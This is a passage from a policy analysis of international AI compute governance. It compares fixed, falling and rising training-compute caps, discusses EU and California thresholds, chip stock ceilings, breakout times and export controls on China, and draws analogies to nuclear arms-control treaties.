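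- *Capability.* Capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, as in Ho and colleagues' formula.

If the cap changes by a factor r each year and efficiency by a factor g, the effective compute of a compliant run after t years is

E(t) = 10^24 × (r × g)^t

Here g is 3, and r is 1 for a fixed cap, 1/3 for a falling one and 2 for a rising one.

| Schedule | Cap after 5 years | Effective compute of a compliant run after 5 years | Speed of progress | Time to match a year-zero model of 10^26 FLOP |
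|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling 3× a year | 4.1×10^21 | 10^24 | 0 | never |
| Fixed | 10^24 | 2.4×10^26 | 41% | 4.2 years |
| Rising 2× a year | 3.2×10^25 | 7.8×10^27 | 66% | 2.6 years |
| No cap | none (largest run 3.1×10^29) | 7.6×10^31 | 100% | already matched |

*Effective compute is in FLOP by the methods of year zero. Speed is the logarithm of yearly growth in effective compute, as a share of the logarithm of growth without a cap.*

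Under the fixed cap, efficiency triples each year and so rises 243-fold (3^5) in five years. A run of 10^24 FLOP in year five is then equivalent to a run of 2.4×10^26 FLOP using year-zero methods. Without a cap, training compute grows 5× a year and efficiency 3×, so effective compute grows 15× a year. A cap that doubles every year reduces that growth to 6×, about two thirds of the uncapped speed on a logarithmic scale (ln 6 / ln 15). A fixed cap reduces it to 3×, or about two fifths of the uncapped speed.

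A cap slows progress less when efficiency grows faster, because more of the progress then comes from efficiency, which the cap doesn't limit. If efficiency grows 6× a year, progress under a fixed cap continues at 53 percent of its uncapped speed, and a compliant run in year five is equivalent to 7.8×10^27 FLOP.

The assumption about uncapped growth matters most for the rising schedule. A run of 3.1×10^29 FLOP would occupy about 37 million H100s, nearly twice the number of frontier AI chips in the world today, for 100 days at 8-bit precision and 50 percent utilization. Developers might well run short of money or electricity before training runs get that large. If uncapped runs grew only 2× a year, a cap that also rose 2× a year would keep new models about 2.6 years behind the uncapped frontier but would not slow the growth in training compute.

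### How long a fixed cap lasts

Scher and colleagues believe that training runs of 10^24 FLOP are not dangerous with current methods. They set the cap there partly because they expected better methods to erode it and wanted a buffer. If danger begins at 10^25 FLOP with the methods available at the start, a fixed cap stays below the danger level for 2.1 years if training efficiency improves 3× a year, or 1.3 years if it improves 6× a year. If danger begins at 10^26 FLOP, those periods are 4.2 and 2.6 years.

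The buffer also shrinks while governments negotiate. The drafters point out that models trained at the cap will be more capable, perhaps much more, by the time an agreement takes effect. They estimate that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about 5×10^24 FLOP to train. A developer who kept to the cap could match that model after about 18 months if training efficiency improves 3× a year, or 11 months if it improves 6× a year.

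Companies can plan data centres around a fixed cap, legislatures only have to ratify it once, and neither side has to trust an international body to reset it fairly. It also gives governments more time to adapt than they would have without a cap. But a fixed cap can look more stable than it is, because a party that obeys the same rule in year one and year five builds very different models.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Hooker's view that hard-coded thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Developers can get around a training cap by letting a finished model use more compute on each problem, because the cap counts only the compute used in training. Even a cap that fell as fast as training efficiency rose would therefore fall too slowly, since it would not account for the gains from this extra compute.

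### Why a falling cap reaches ordinary computers

To hold capability constant, the training cap has to fall as fast as efficiency rises. If efficiency triples each year, a cap of 10^24 FLOP has to fall to 3.3×10^23 after one year and 1.1×10^23 after two. It reaches 10^22 after about 4.2 years, or about 2.6 years if efficiency rises sixfold each year.

At that point, anyone with 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unsupervised, could break the cap in little more than a week. Inspectors would have to supervise smaller clusters to maintain the initial level of assurance, and Scher and colleagues note that the limit on unsupervised clusters would have to shrink at the same rate of 3× a year. It would fall from 16 H100s to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years. After two and a half years, a single H100 would need supervision.

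The draft's lower threshold would come under the same pressure. The draft requires advance approval for training runs above 10^22 FLOP, a level set partly so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. If this threshold stayed a hundredfold below the top cap, it would fall to 10^20 FLOP by the time the cap reached 10^22. Sixteen H100s finish a run of that size in under two hours, and inspectors could not read the code for every such run.

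Barnett expects compute-based governance to become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card can train a catastrophically dangerous model. A rough calculation shows how far off that may be. Suppose such a card has a fifth of an H100's capacity and danger begins at 10^26 FLOP by the methods of year zero. In a year of continuous running, the card completes about 6×10^21 FLOP, so efficiency would have to rise 16,000-fold:

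| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until one card is enough |
|---|---|
| 2× | 14 years |
| 3× | 8.8 years |
| 6× | 5.4 years |

Faster cards would bring forward the date when inspectors can no longer enforce the cap, while the cards' limited memory would delay it, since a large model does not fit on one card. The date depends far more on how fast training methods improve than on the cap. A falling cap keeps the permitted level of capability constant, but only restrictions on research can postpone that date.

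A falling cap also makes cheating more rewarding. Suppose a party secretly trains a model with 10^26 FLOP in year five. Under the fixed cap, it uses 100 times as much computation as rivals that comply, which is worth about 17 months of frontier progress on Ho and colleagues' scale. Its advantage grows to 24,300-fold, or about three years, under the falling cap and shrinks to about threefold, or four months, under the rising cap.

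Developers of specialized systems have a different complaint, which is that the estimates of 3× or 6× a year describe general models, mostly language models. If efficiency improves more slowly in another field, such as weather forecasting, a cap lowered at the rate for language models makes the best models that field may train weaker each year, even though its models have become no more dangerous.

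Negotiators cannot know in advance how fast the cap should fall. If a treaty cuts the cap by a factor of three each year and efficiency rises sixfold, the effective compute of the largest permitted run still doubles every year and is 32 times higher after five years. If efficiency only doubles each year, that effective compute shrinks by a third annually.

### Schedules in arms control

Nuclear treaties have used fixed and falling limits, but not rising ones. The 150-kiloton limit on underground tests has not changed since 1976. Better missile guidance made high yields less important, but it did not help anyone develop a larger warhead, so the limit restricted that development as strictly as before. A fixed training cap weakens more directly, because better methods improve the models that the cap is meant to hold back.

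START I set a falling limit under which the United States and the Soviet Union each had to remove more than 4,000 warheads to reach 6,000, in three phases over seven years. They could write the dates into the treaty because they knew what they held and how quickly crews could dismantle it. A falling training cap would have to follow a rate of progress that researchers can barely measure, let alone predict.

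START's ceiling of 6,000 warheads also left each side with fewer weapons than before. But a training cap that falls by a factor of three each year only keeps new models at the same level of capability, and the stronger models that already exist stay in use.

Late cuts are also harder to correct in AI than in nuclear arms control. Russia could build up beyond New START's warhead limit and still remove the excess before the deadline. If a training cap comes down six months too late, developers may already have legally trained a more dangerous model, and they could not prove that they had deleted every copy. A falling cap therefore has to come down before new methods make it too high, and its drafters need to err on the low side.

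The comprehensive test ban set the limit at zero, which never needs updating. Weapons laboratories could accept zero because they could still maintain their existing warheads without nuclear explosions. A training cap of zero FLOP would ban all machine learning, including spam filters. Negotiators therefore have to choose a positive number and then keep the cap effective as the technology advances.

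### Who may change the number

In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body proposes changes to the thresholds. Its Director-General can put a change into force immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. This power covers the training thresholds, the size of clusters that need supervision and the boundaries of banned research. An emergency change lasts 30 days, after which it needs the approval of the Executive Council. The Council begins with the United States and China as its only members and decides by consensus.

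This procedure suits a sudden discovery. If an invention reduced training compute by as much as the Transformer did, an estimated 7.2-fold, the Director-General could lower the cap from 10^24 to 1.4×10^23 FLOP the same day.

The procedure works less well against steady progress. Efficiency rises in 30 days by about 9 percent if it triples each year and 16 percent if it grows sixfold, so the technical body could hardly call each month's progress an emergency. It would have to propose ordinary cuts, which either country could block. If one did, the threshold would stay the same while capability rose, so a deadlock would favour whichever country wanted looser limits.

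The European Union uses the opposite default for the 10^25 FLOP threshold in its AI Act. The European Commission can amend the threshold by a *delegated act*, a rule it adopts under powers the legislature has given it. Under *Article 97* of the AI Act, the Commission first consults experts from the member states. The delegated act then takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, objects within three months. Either body can extend that period by another three months, and either can revoke the Commission's power.

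*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites this procedure as an example of how regulators can revise a threshold quickly without a full vote of Parliament. The procedure is fast for legislation, but over a six-month wait efficiency still rises 1.7-fold if it grows 3× a year and 2.4-fold if it grows 6×. Some draft treaties instead have the parties review the cap at a yearly conference, so efficiency could rise three- to sixfold between meetings. The parties can compensate for slow procedures by setting each new cap low enough to last until the next review.

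Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts track a broad set of capability tests and adjust the cap when a model reaches a known score with less computation than before. If a score that once took 10^24 FLOP now takes 2×10^23, efficiency has risen fivefold and the cap should fall by the same factor. They would also add a substantial safety margin because such tests are still imprecise.

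Under the MIRI draft, a technical body would collect some of the data for this by evaluating models trained between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, partly to learn about progress that happens despite the research ban. But an impressive result could lower the cap for everyone, so developers would have a reason to hide their best methods or hold back their models' scores. Inspectors who can read the training code, as the draft requires, could catch some of this concealment.

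The rules for counting FLOP need as much attention as the threshold itself. Counting 8-bit operations at half weight, for example, would let developers who train at that precision perform twice as many operations under the same cap. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends regularly updating both thresholds and accounting standards.

### Thresholds already in law

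The compute thresholds in force today mostly trigger extra duties, and a developer may train above them. Under the EU rule as it stood on 27 July 2026, set out in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities". This classes it as a model with *systemic risk*, the AI Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. According to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

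California's 2025 law on frontier AI has a similar threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Developers who exceed it must publish information about their models and report serious safety incidents, but they don't need permission to train.

The EU's training threshold can be too low or too high without doing much harm. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a developer above the threshold can contest the classification by showing that the model's capabilities pose no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a dangerous model below the threshold.

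Unlike a cap, a trigger also raises the question of whether it should follow the frontier or a fixed level of capability. The AI Act directs the Commission to take account of algorithmic improvements, which let smaller runs produce the same capability and so are a reason to lower the threshold. But the Commission describes the threshold's purpose as singling out the most advanced models, which is a reason to raise it as training runs grow. After three years, a threshold that started at 10^25 FLOP would have risen to 1.25×10^27 if it followed the frontier at 5× a year, or fallen to 3.7×10^23 if it tracked constant capability at 3× a year.

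A fixed threshold can cover a growing number of models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 will exceed 10^26, and warns that regulators may struggle to supervise so many. A regulator concerned about paperwork would therefore raise the threshold, while one who wants it to match a fixed level of danger would lower it and accept even more models to supervise.

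The EU has done neither, although the Commission has had the power to amend the threshold since August 2024. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (February 2026) reported that an internal Commission note, seen by the news service MLex, listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. The threshold in the July text of the Act is still 10^25.

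On 2 August the Commission gained powers to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine their developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Enforcement began with a training threshold that Bertuzzi traces to 2023. The delay suggests that a treaty body with a fast amendment procedure might still leave its cap unchanged for years, especially if every change brought a dispute about predictability for companies.

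*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, advises policymakers to plan to replace a threshold's metric as well as update its value. Replacing the metric is easier for a trigger than for a cap. A regulator can add the number of users or a test score to a list of criteria, but a treaty that prohibits a run in advance can use only metrics that inspectors can check before the run starts.

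### Raising a cap on evidence of safety

A cap could also rise when developers show that they can control stronger models. Scher and colleagues would lift their restrictions only under demanding conditions, which they leave open to debate. They suggest a research field with a years-long record of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and an established consensus that its methods would work for superintelligence. They also want strong controls against misuse and a cautious development project under global monitoring. They think meeting these conditions could take decades.

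Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, likewise proposes hard caps, which cover the computation used to run models as well as to train them. He would allow more powerful and autonomous systems only after people have the scientific understanding and institutions to build them safely.

The exceptions in the MIRI draft are a limited form of conditional increase, since each raises the limit for only one project. They can cover safety evaluations, and either the United States or China can veto them.

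Conditional increases would give developers a commercial reason to invest in safety research, since better evidence would allow them larger training runs. Small increases would also let evaluators study a slightly stronger model before anyone builds a much stronger one, and would give the parties more chances to stop. On Ho and colleagues' scale, doubling the cap adds about 0.12 units of capability, or ten to eleven weeks of frontier progress, while a tenfold increase adds about eight months.

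The main objection is that success with weak models may prove little about strong ones. Scher and colleagues expect much harder problems to appear only at levels of capability where people could not recover from a failure. Countries and companies that want to train larger models would also have an incentive to accept thin evidence. If they were wrong, lowering the cap again would not remove the models they had already trained.

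Conditional increases also matter little if the cap is otherwise fixed. By Ho and colleagues' estimate, developers would gain as much from 16 months of better methods as from a tenfold increase in the cap, and they would not have to show any evidence. To make progress depend on evidence, a treaty would have to let the cap fall by default and require the parties to agree before they skip a cut or raise the cap. If the United States and China disagreed, the cap would keep falling, and the country that wanted larger runs would have to persuade the other that those runs were safe.

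## What a chip stock limit does to deployment and to training

A ceiling on AI chips limits how many copies of a model a party can run at once, much as a ceiling on launchers limits how many missiles it can fire. It also limits training, which uses the same chips, so negotiators cannot set the two limits separately. If the ceiling were low enough to hold training runs below 10^24 FLOP, a whole country could run only a few thousand copies of a large model. A ceiling high enough for today's level of use would also allow training runs well beyond the current frontier.

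### How many copies a stock can run

The number of copies that a stock of chips can run at once is

copies = chips × operations per second per chip × utilization / operations per second per copy

A model writes text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it performs one multiplication and one addition with each of its *active parameters*, the ones it uses for that token. A model with 100 billion active parameters therefore needs about 2×10^11 operations per token, or 10^13 a second if it writes 50 tokens a second. An H100 at 20 percent utilization performs about 2×10^14 operations a second, enough to run 20 copies of the model, so a million H100s can run about 20 million copies.

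The owner can run fewer copies at a higher speed. The same million chips could run 10 million copies at 100 tokens a second. A stock limit therefore does not achieve one aim of the caps Aguirre proposes, which is to keep AI from operating too quickly.

The second half of the mapping holds as long as the model and its workload stay the same. A party that loses half its chips loses half its copies. But the ceiling limits only the number of operations, and developers keep finding ways to do more with each one. According to Epoch AI, the cost of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Part of that fall comes from cheaper chips, so the computation needed has fallen by less. If the computation needed fell only threefold a year, a frozen stock would do 27 times as much work after three years. MIRVs had a similar effect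 under the launcher freeze of 1972.

### Why memory lowers the number

Chips often cannot use even 20 percent of their computing capacity, because they spend their time fetching data from memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and can move about 3 terabytes a second between that memory and its processing cores, as *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* explains. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up 100 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so a single copy needs two H100s. The two chips must read all the parameters to write each token, and they can do this about 60 times a second. If they serve one user, they write about 60 tokens a second and use about 0.6 percent of their computing capacity.

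Operators reduce this waste by *batching*, or serving many users together so that each reading of the parameters produces a token for every user. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models the effect for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, on racks of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips. With short requests, a rack's output keeps rising until the rack serves about 870 users at once. A party with too few users to fill such batches gets less output from each chip.

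Each copy also needs its own memory to store intermediate results from the text it has processed so far. For Kimi K2.6, this takes about 280 megabytes after 8,000 tokens, which implies about 4.5 gigabytes after 128,000. Twenty copies at the longer length would need 90 gigabytes for this alone, which is more memory than an H100 has.

The chip must also reread each store for every new token. Epoch AI estimates from 111 test runs that chips reach about 30 percent of their peak memory speed in practice. At that rate, an H100 could read memory fast enough for about four such copies at 50 tokens a second.

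Epoch AI's figures for all the world's Blackwell chips show how much the length of the text matters. At the end of 2025, these 3.4 million chips were equivalent to roughly 8 million H100s and made up about 40 percent of the world's AI computing capacity.

| Tokens read per 1,000 written | Tokens written per second | Copies at 50 tokens a second | Copies per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 400 million | 50 |
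| 25,000 | 6 billion | 120 million | 15 |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 10 million | 1.25 |

*The first two columns are Epoch AI's estimates for Kimi K2.6, and the other two follow from them.*

The number of copies per chip falls 40-fold from the top row to the bottom, because a longer text takes more computation to read and more memory to hold. Agents that work through large codebases are closest to the bottom row. A limit of a million H100-equivalents might allow 50 million copies that answer short questions, or just over a million agents.

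Chips are improving fastest at the kind of work agents do. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for this work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A chip stock limit set in operations per second would not reflect that difference.

Capping the chip stock at its present level would soon restrict AI use. Epoch AI puts demand at between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second and thinks it is growing about tenfold a year, while capacity grows 3.4-fold. If a shortage develops, Epoch expects access to the most capable models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones. A treaty cap would probably have the same effects sooner.

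### The largest training run a stock allows

A million H100s at 40 percent utilization could perform about 3.4×10^27 FLOP in 100 days. That is nearly seven times the compute of the largest training run known to Epoch AI, that of xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5×10^26 FLOP.

Each H100 contributes about 3.4×10^21 FLOP in those 100 days. To keep 100-day runs below 10^24 FLOP, a stock limit alone would therefore have to cap a party at about 290 chips, or half as many if it trained at 8-bit precision. If the party was willing to train for a year, the cap would have to fall from 290 to 80.

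| H100s | Copies | Largest 100-day run (FLOP) | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 290 | 5,800 | 10^24 | 100 days | 28 years |
| 10,000 | 200,000 | 3.4×10^25 | 2.9 days | 10 months |
| 100,000 | 2 million | 3.4×10^26 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 1 million | 20 million | 3.4×10^27 | 42 minutes | 2.9 days |

*Copies are of the model with 100 billion active parameters, at 20 percent utilization and without the memory limits. Training is at 16-bit precision and 40 percent utilization, and assumes that any number of chips can work together without loss.*

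In 100 days, about 900 H100s could perform the 3×10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, so a chip stock limit would have to be extremely low to prevent a party from training such a model.

A chip stock limit hurts deployment more than it hurts frontier capability. Suppose a treaty cuts a party's stock from a million H100s to 100,000. The party can then run 90 percent fewer copies of its models. Its largest 100-day training run also shrinks tenfold, but because Ho and colleagues' formula is logarithmic, this sets the party back only about eight months in frontier progress. It can recover some of that progress by training for longer, but waiting doesn't help it serve the users it has lost the capacity for.

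The party can also move chips between deployment and training. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used more of its computing capacity for research and development than for inference in 2024, then split it about evenly in 2025. Under a chip stock limit, it could protect its training runs by serving fewer customers.

Geography also limits training somewhat, because the chips in a large run need fast connections. A stock spread over many sites therefore supports a smaller run than the table shows. But Epoch AI found that the record for a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts that at 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Colossus 2 therefore has about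 1.2 million H100-equivalents, so the million-chip run in the table could take place in one building complex.

### How many chips there are

Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Perhaps 12 to 16 million of these were running, because new chips take time to install. The stock tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI expects it to grow another two- to threefold in 2026, to between 40 and 60 million. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* earlier projected a stock of 100 million by the end of 2027, which still looks plausible.

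These totals are rough. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* reports that most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. It covers only the largest chip designers and does not subtract chips that owners have retired.

| Holder | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Largest 100-day run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 14 million | 4.9×10^28 |
| China | 2 million | 6.8×10^27 |
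| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 6.0×10^27 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 5.4×10^27 |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 4.1×10^27 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 3.4×10^27 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | 2.1×10^27 |

*The national figures apply Epoch AI's shares of all AI computing capacity since 2022, 72 percent for the United States and about 10 percent for China, to the 20 million sold. The company figures are its median estimates of what each one used. The last column assumes that every chip joins one run at 40 percent utilization.*

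OpenAI alone used nearly as much computing capacity as all of China had. But the five companies together used about 6 million H100-equivalents, less than half of what was running worldwide. The rest served other purposes, such as choosing posts and advertisements for social media feeds, image generation and biological research. If a treaty halved the world's stock, the five companies could in principle outbid these other users and keep every chip they had. A moderate ceiling might therefore not reduce frontier training.

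Unrecorded chips make national ceilings harder to verify. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's total. The range spans 1.3 million chips, more than 4,000 times the number a party needs for a 100-day run of 10^24 FLOP. An error that large could be tolerable under a ceiling in the tens of millions, but not under a ceiling low enough to restrain training.

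### Breakout from a large stock

Under an agreement that leaves chips in place, breakout can be very fast. If scaling were perfect, so that doubling the chips always halved the time, a million H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in about 42 minutes and 10^26 in about three days. The Horinger site would take about nine hours to pass 10^24 and about 36 days to pass 10^26.

Real runs take longer. Training is a long sequence of updates, and the chips have to exchange results after each one, so extra chips help less and less. Engineers also have to prepare data and test their code, although a party that planned to break out could do much of this beforehand.

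The first 42 minutes would also produce nothing new, because developers have already trained many models above 10^24 FLOP. A million H100s would need at least 15 days to exceed the computation used to train Grok 4, and almost ten months to reach 10^28 FLOP. Which of these times matters depends on how large a run would have to be to produce superintelligence, and nobody knows that.

Scher and colleagues respond to the objection that leaving chips in place would let a country break out of the agreement too quickly. They estimate that if governments dismantled the chips and their supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. But they are optimistic that strong verification and the political will to enforce the agreement would stop rogue states even with the chips in place. They concede that they may not have found the best balance between cost and effectiveness.

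This reply is convincing for a small country with a few thousand chips, which would need months or years for a very large run. It is less convincing for the United States and China, which hold most of the chips and cannot easily be coerced by any other country. Enforcement in the MIRI draft starts with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and sanctions rarely change a government's course within 15 days. Inspectors inside the data centres could report the run within hours, but the other side would then have to decide quickly whether to tolerate or sabotage it.

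Breakout time is inversely proportional to the chip stock, so a smaller cut such as halving the stock only doubles the time. For a run of 10^26 FLOP to take a year, a party could keep no more than about 8,000 H100s, which is enough to run 160,000 copies of the model in the worked case. If a party's stock tripled in a year, as the world's did in 2025, its breakout time would fall by two thirds. This is the main reason the MIRI draft includes an optional limit on chip production.

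### What export controls on China show about scarcity

No country has accepted a ceiling on its AI chips, so the closest evidence comes from the US export controls that have restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. In written testimony to the US House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the researcher Kyle Chan wrote that Chinese companies had far less computing power than American ones because of the controls, weaker domestic chips and a lack of capital. They compensated with better algorithms and engineering.

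Chan gives two examples of techniques that let a fixed stock of chips do more. Chinese developers rely heavily on *mixture-of-experts* models, which activate only some of their parameters for each token. A model that activates a tenth of its parameters needs about a tenth of the operations, so the same chips can run up to ten times as many copies, although their memory still has to hold the whole model. DeepSeek also developed DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which reduces the computation and memory a model needs.

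It is less certain that scarcity caused these gains. As with MIRVs, the technique came before the limit, since Google's researchers had trained large mixture-of-experts language models before the controls began. American companies also want to run their models cheaply. The controls probably led Chinese developers to adopt the technique more widely than they would have otherwise, but American developers can use the same methods on many more chips.

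Scarcity also seems to have limited deployment. In February 2025, soon after releasing its R1 model, DeepSeek stopped selling new credit to developers for almost three weeks because it was short of server capacity. It had a competitive model but could not serve everyone who wanted it, as the deployment formula would predict. The export controls were probably not the only cause, since a sudden rush of customers can overwhelm any company. OpenAI, which could buy any chip it wanted, temporarily restricted image generation the following month because of a similar rush.

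The effect on capability appears smaller. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. China has about a seventh of the American computing capacity, and on Ho and colleagues' scale a sevenfold difference in training computation corresponds to a gap of about seven months. The two figures may be close by coincidence, because a country's chip stock does not determine the size of its training runs, and Chinese developers may also have learned from the output of American models. But they are consistent with the logarithmic relation, in which a large shortage of chips produces a fairly small gap in capability.

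Some analysts believe that the controls are working and that the United States should keep them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that China needs both high-quality chips and very large numbers of them. Production is a weak point for China, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security told TIME that limited access to advanced chips had been "the primary constraint on China's AI progress". She was criticizing a Trump administration rule, announced in January, that could let Chinese companies buy 890,000 Nvidia H200 chips. TIME cited reports that Chinese customs officials at first blocked the imports.

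Others think the controls are helping China build a rival industry. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train new ones, and that efficient open models are gaining users. The shift in training is likely to be slow. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. They can still train on domestic chips, but at a higher cost.

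The H200 rule shows why the two sides can draw different conclusions from the same shortage. An H200 performs about as many operations per second as an H100, so 890,000 of them would raise China's stock at the end of 2025 by almost half. By the deployment formula, they could run about 18 million more copies of the model in the worked example. But if China's training runs grew in the same proportion, capability would gain only about six weeks of frontier progress. Egan's concern is therefore easier to justify for deployment than for the size of training runs, although extra chips would also let Chinese researchers run more experiments and find better methods sooner.

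Smuggling might be less common under a treaty ceiling than under the export controls, because China would have agreed to the ceiling and would have inspectors in its data centres. The ceiling would also apply to the United States, so American developers would have the same reason as DeepSeek to get more out of every chip.

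## Units of count, replacement and modernization under a ceiling

A ceiling of a million AI chips and a ceiling of a million H100-equivalents allow the same stock as long as every chip is an H100. When faster chips go on sale, a party at the chip ceiling can replace its old chips one for one and gain capacity, while a party at the capacity ceiling has to give up more old chips than it adds.

A ceiling restrains improvements in quality only if they use up some of the allowance, which depends on the unit of count. The ceiling also needs a rule on replacement, because missiles, ships and chips wear out. Gessert and Cover (1976), in *Qualitative Constraints on Conventional Armaments*, a study for the US arms control agency, argue that even a numerical ceiling reflects a judgement about which qualities place a weapon in the counted category.

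### Launchers, warheads and throw-weight

The nuclear treaties limited launchers, warheads and *throw-weight*. SALT II, reproduced in The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, defines throw-weight as the combined weight of a missile's warheads, the device that releases them and any decoys. Throw-weight measures a missile's capacity however its owner uses it, as rated speed does for a chip.

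SALT II limited throw-weight only per missile. Neither side could develop a long-range land-based missile with a greater throw-weight than the heaviest one either had deployed at signing. START I added a ceiling of 3,600 metric tons on the total throw-weight of each side's missiles.

| The ceiling counts | What uses up the allowance | What stays free |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers (SALT I) | another launcher | more warheads per missile, better accuracy |
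| Warheads (START I, New START) | another warhead | accuracy, yield, reliability |
| Total throw-weight (START I) | a larger missile | accuracy, lighter warheads |
| Tons of warship (Washington) | a larger ship | better guns and engines of the same weight |

A treaty also has to say how inspectors count the unit. Inspectors cannot easily see warheads, so SALT II kept the Vladivostok rule of counting MIRVed missiles by type. START I assigned a fixed number of warheads to each missile type. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, a US government commentary for the Senate, New START instead counted the warheads actually on each missile. It made an exception for bombers, counting each as one warhead, partly because neither side kept nuclear weapons loaded on them from day to day.

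A chip treaty could likewise assign each chip its rated peak speed or measure the operations it performs. Rated speed is easier to check, but a party would get no credit for leaving chips idle. The treaty would also have to define when a chip starts to count. New START, reproduced in NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, counts the first stage of a missile stored in stages as the whole missile. Without a similar rule for chips, a party could store processors and memory separately and assemble them after leaving the agreement.

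### Chips, operations, memory and power

Even "one chip" is ambiguous. An H100 contains a single processor *die*, or piece of silicon, while its successor, the B200, contains two that work as one. A B200 performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second, 2.3 times as many as an H100, but each of its dies is only 14 percent faster than the H100's. Cerebras makes a single processor from an entire silicon wafer. A ceiling on the number of chips would encourage such designs, much as SALT I encouraged putting several warheads on each missile.

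US export controls avoid this problem by rating chips according to *total processing performance* (TPP):

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulates per second × bit length

A multiply-accumulate is one multiplication and one addition, which is why the formula doubles it. An H100 performs 494.5 trillion of them a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. With 8-bit numbers it performs twice as many, and the TPP stays the same. (By coincidence, 16 H100s together also perform 15,824 trillion operations a second.)

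Scher and colleagues define an H100-equivalent as either 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second or a TPP of 15,824. The two definitions agree for the H100 but not for every later chip. Nvidia's B300 is about as fast as the B200 on 16-bit numbers but much faster on 4-bit ones, which are useful mainly for inference. The B300 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents by its 16-bit speed and around 3.5 by its highest TPP. Across a large stock, that difference would matter more than most of the cheating that inspectors are likely to find, so negotiators would have to choose one definition.

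The MIRI draft also counts training runs differently from chips. An 8-bit operation contributes half as much to a chip's TPP as a 16-bit one, but it counts in full towards the training cap. Training at lower precision therefore uses up the cap faster but takes up no more of a chip ceiling.

A chip's speed is also a poor measure of its memory, which often limits how many copies of a model it can run. Scher and colleagues consider operations per second more important overall, but their definition of a covered cluster also includes memory. A cluster must be in a declared facility if it exceeds either the computing capacity of 16 H100s or their combined memory of 1,280 gigabytes. The memory limit is meant to prevent secret training spread over many small clusters. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, share connections faster than 25 gigabits a second, or work together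 over a network.

For some chips, the memory limit is much stricter than the capacity limit:

| Chip | TPP | Memory (GB) | Most chips by capacity | Most chips by memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 80 | 50 | 16 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 96 | 106 | 13 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 80 | 16 | 16 |
| H200 | 15,824 | 141 | 16 | 9 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 180 | 7 | 7 |

*The last two columns divide the draft's limits by Nvidia's specifications and round down. The lower of the two applies.*

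The H20 shows why a limit on operations alone is not enough. Nvidia designed it for Chinese customers after the United States tightened its export controls in October 2023, and its TPP is just below 2,400, one of the thresholds in those controls. But the H20 has more and faster memory than an H100, so it is well suited to inference. The US government began requiring export licences for it in April 2025, citing its memory and connection speeds. The MIRI draft would allow 106 H20s outside supervision if it limited only operations, but its memory limit reduces that to 13.

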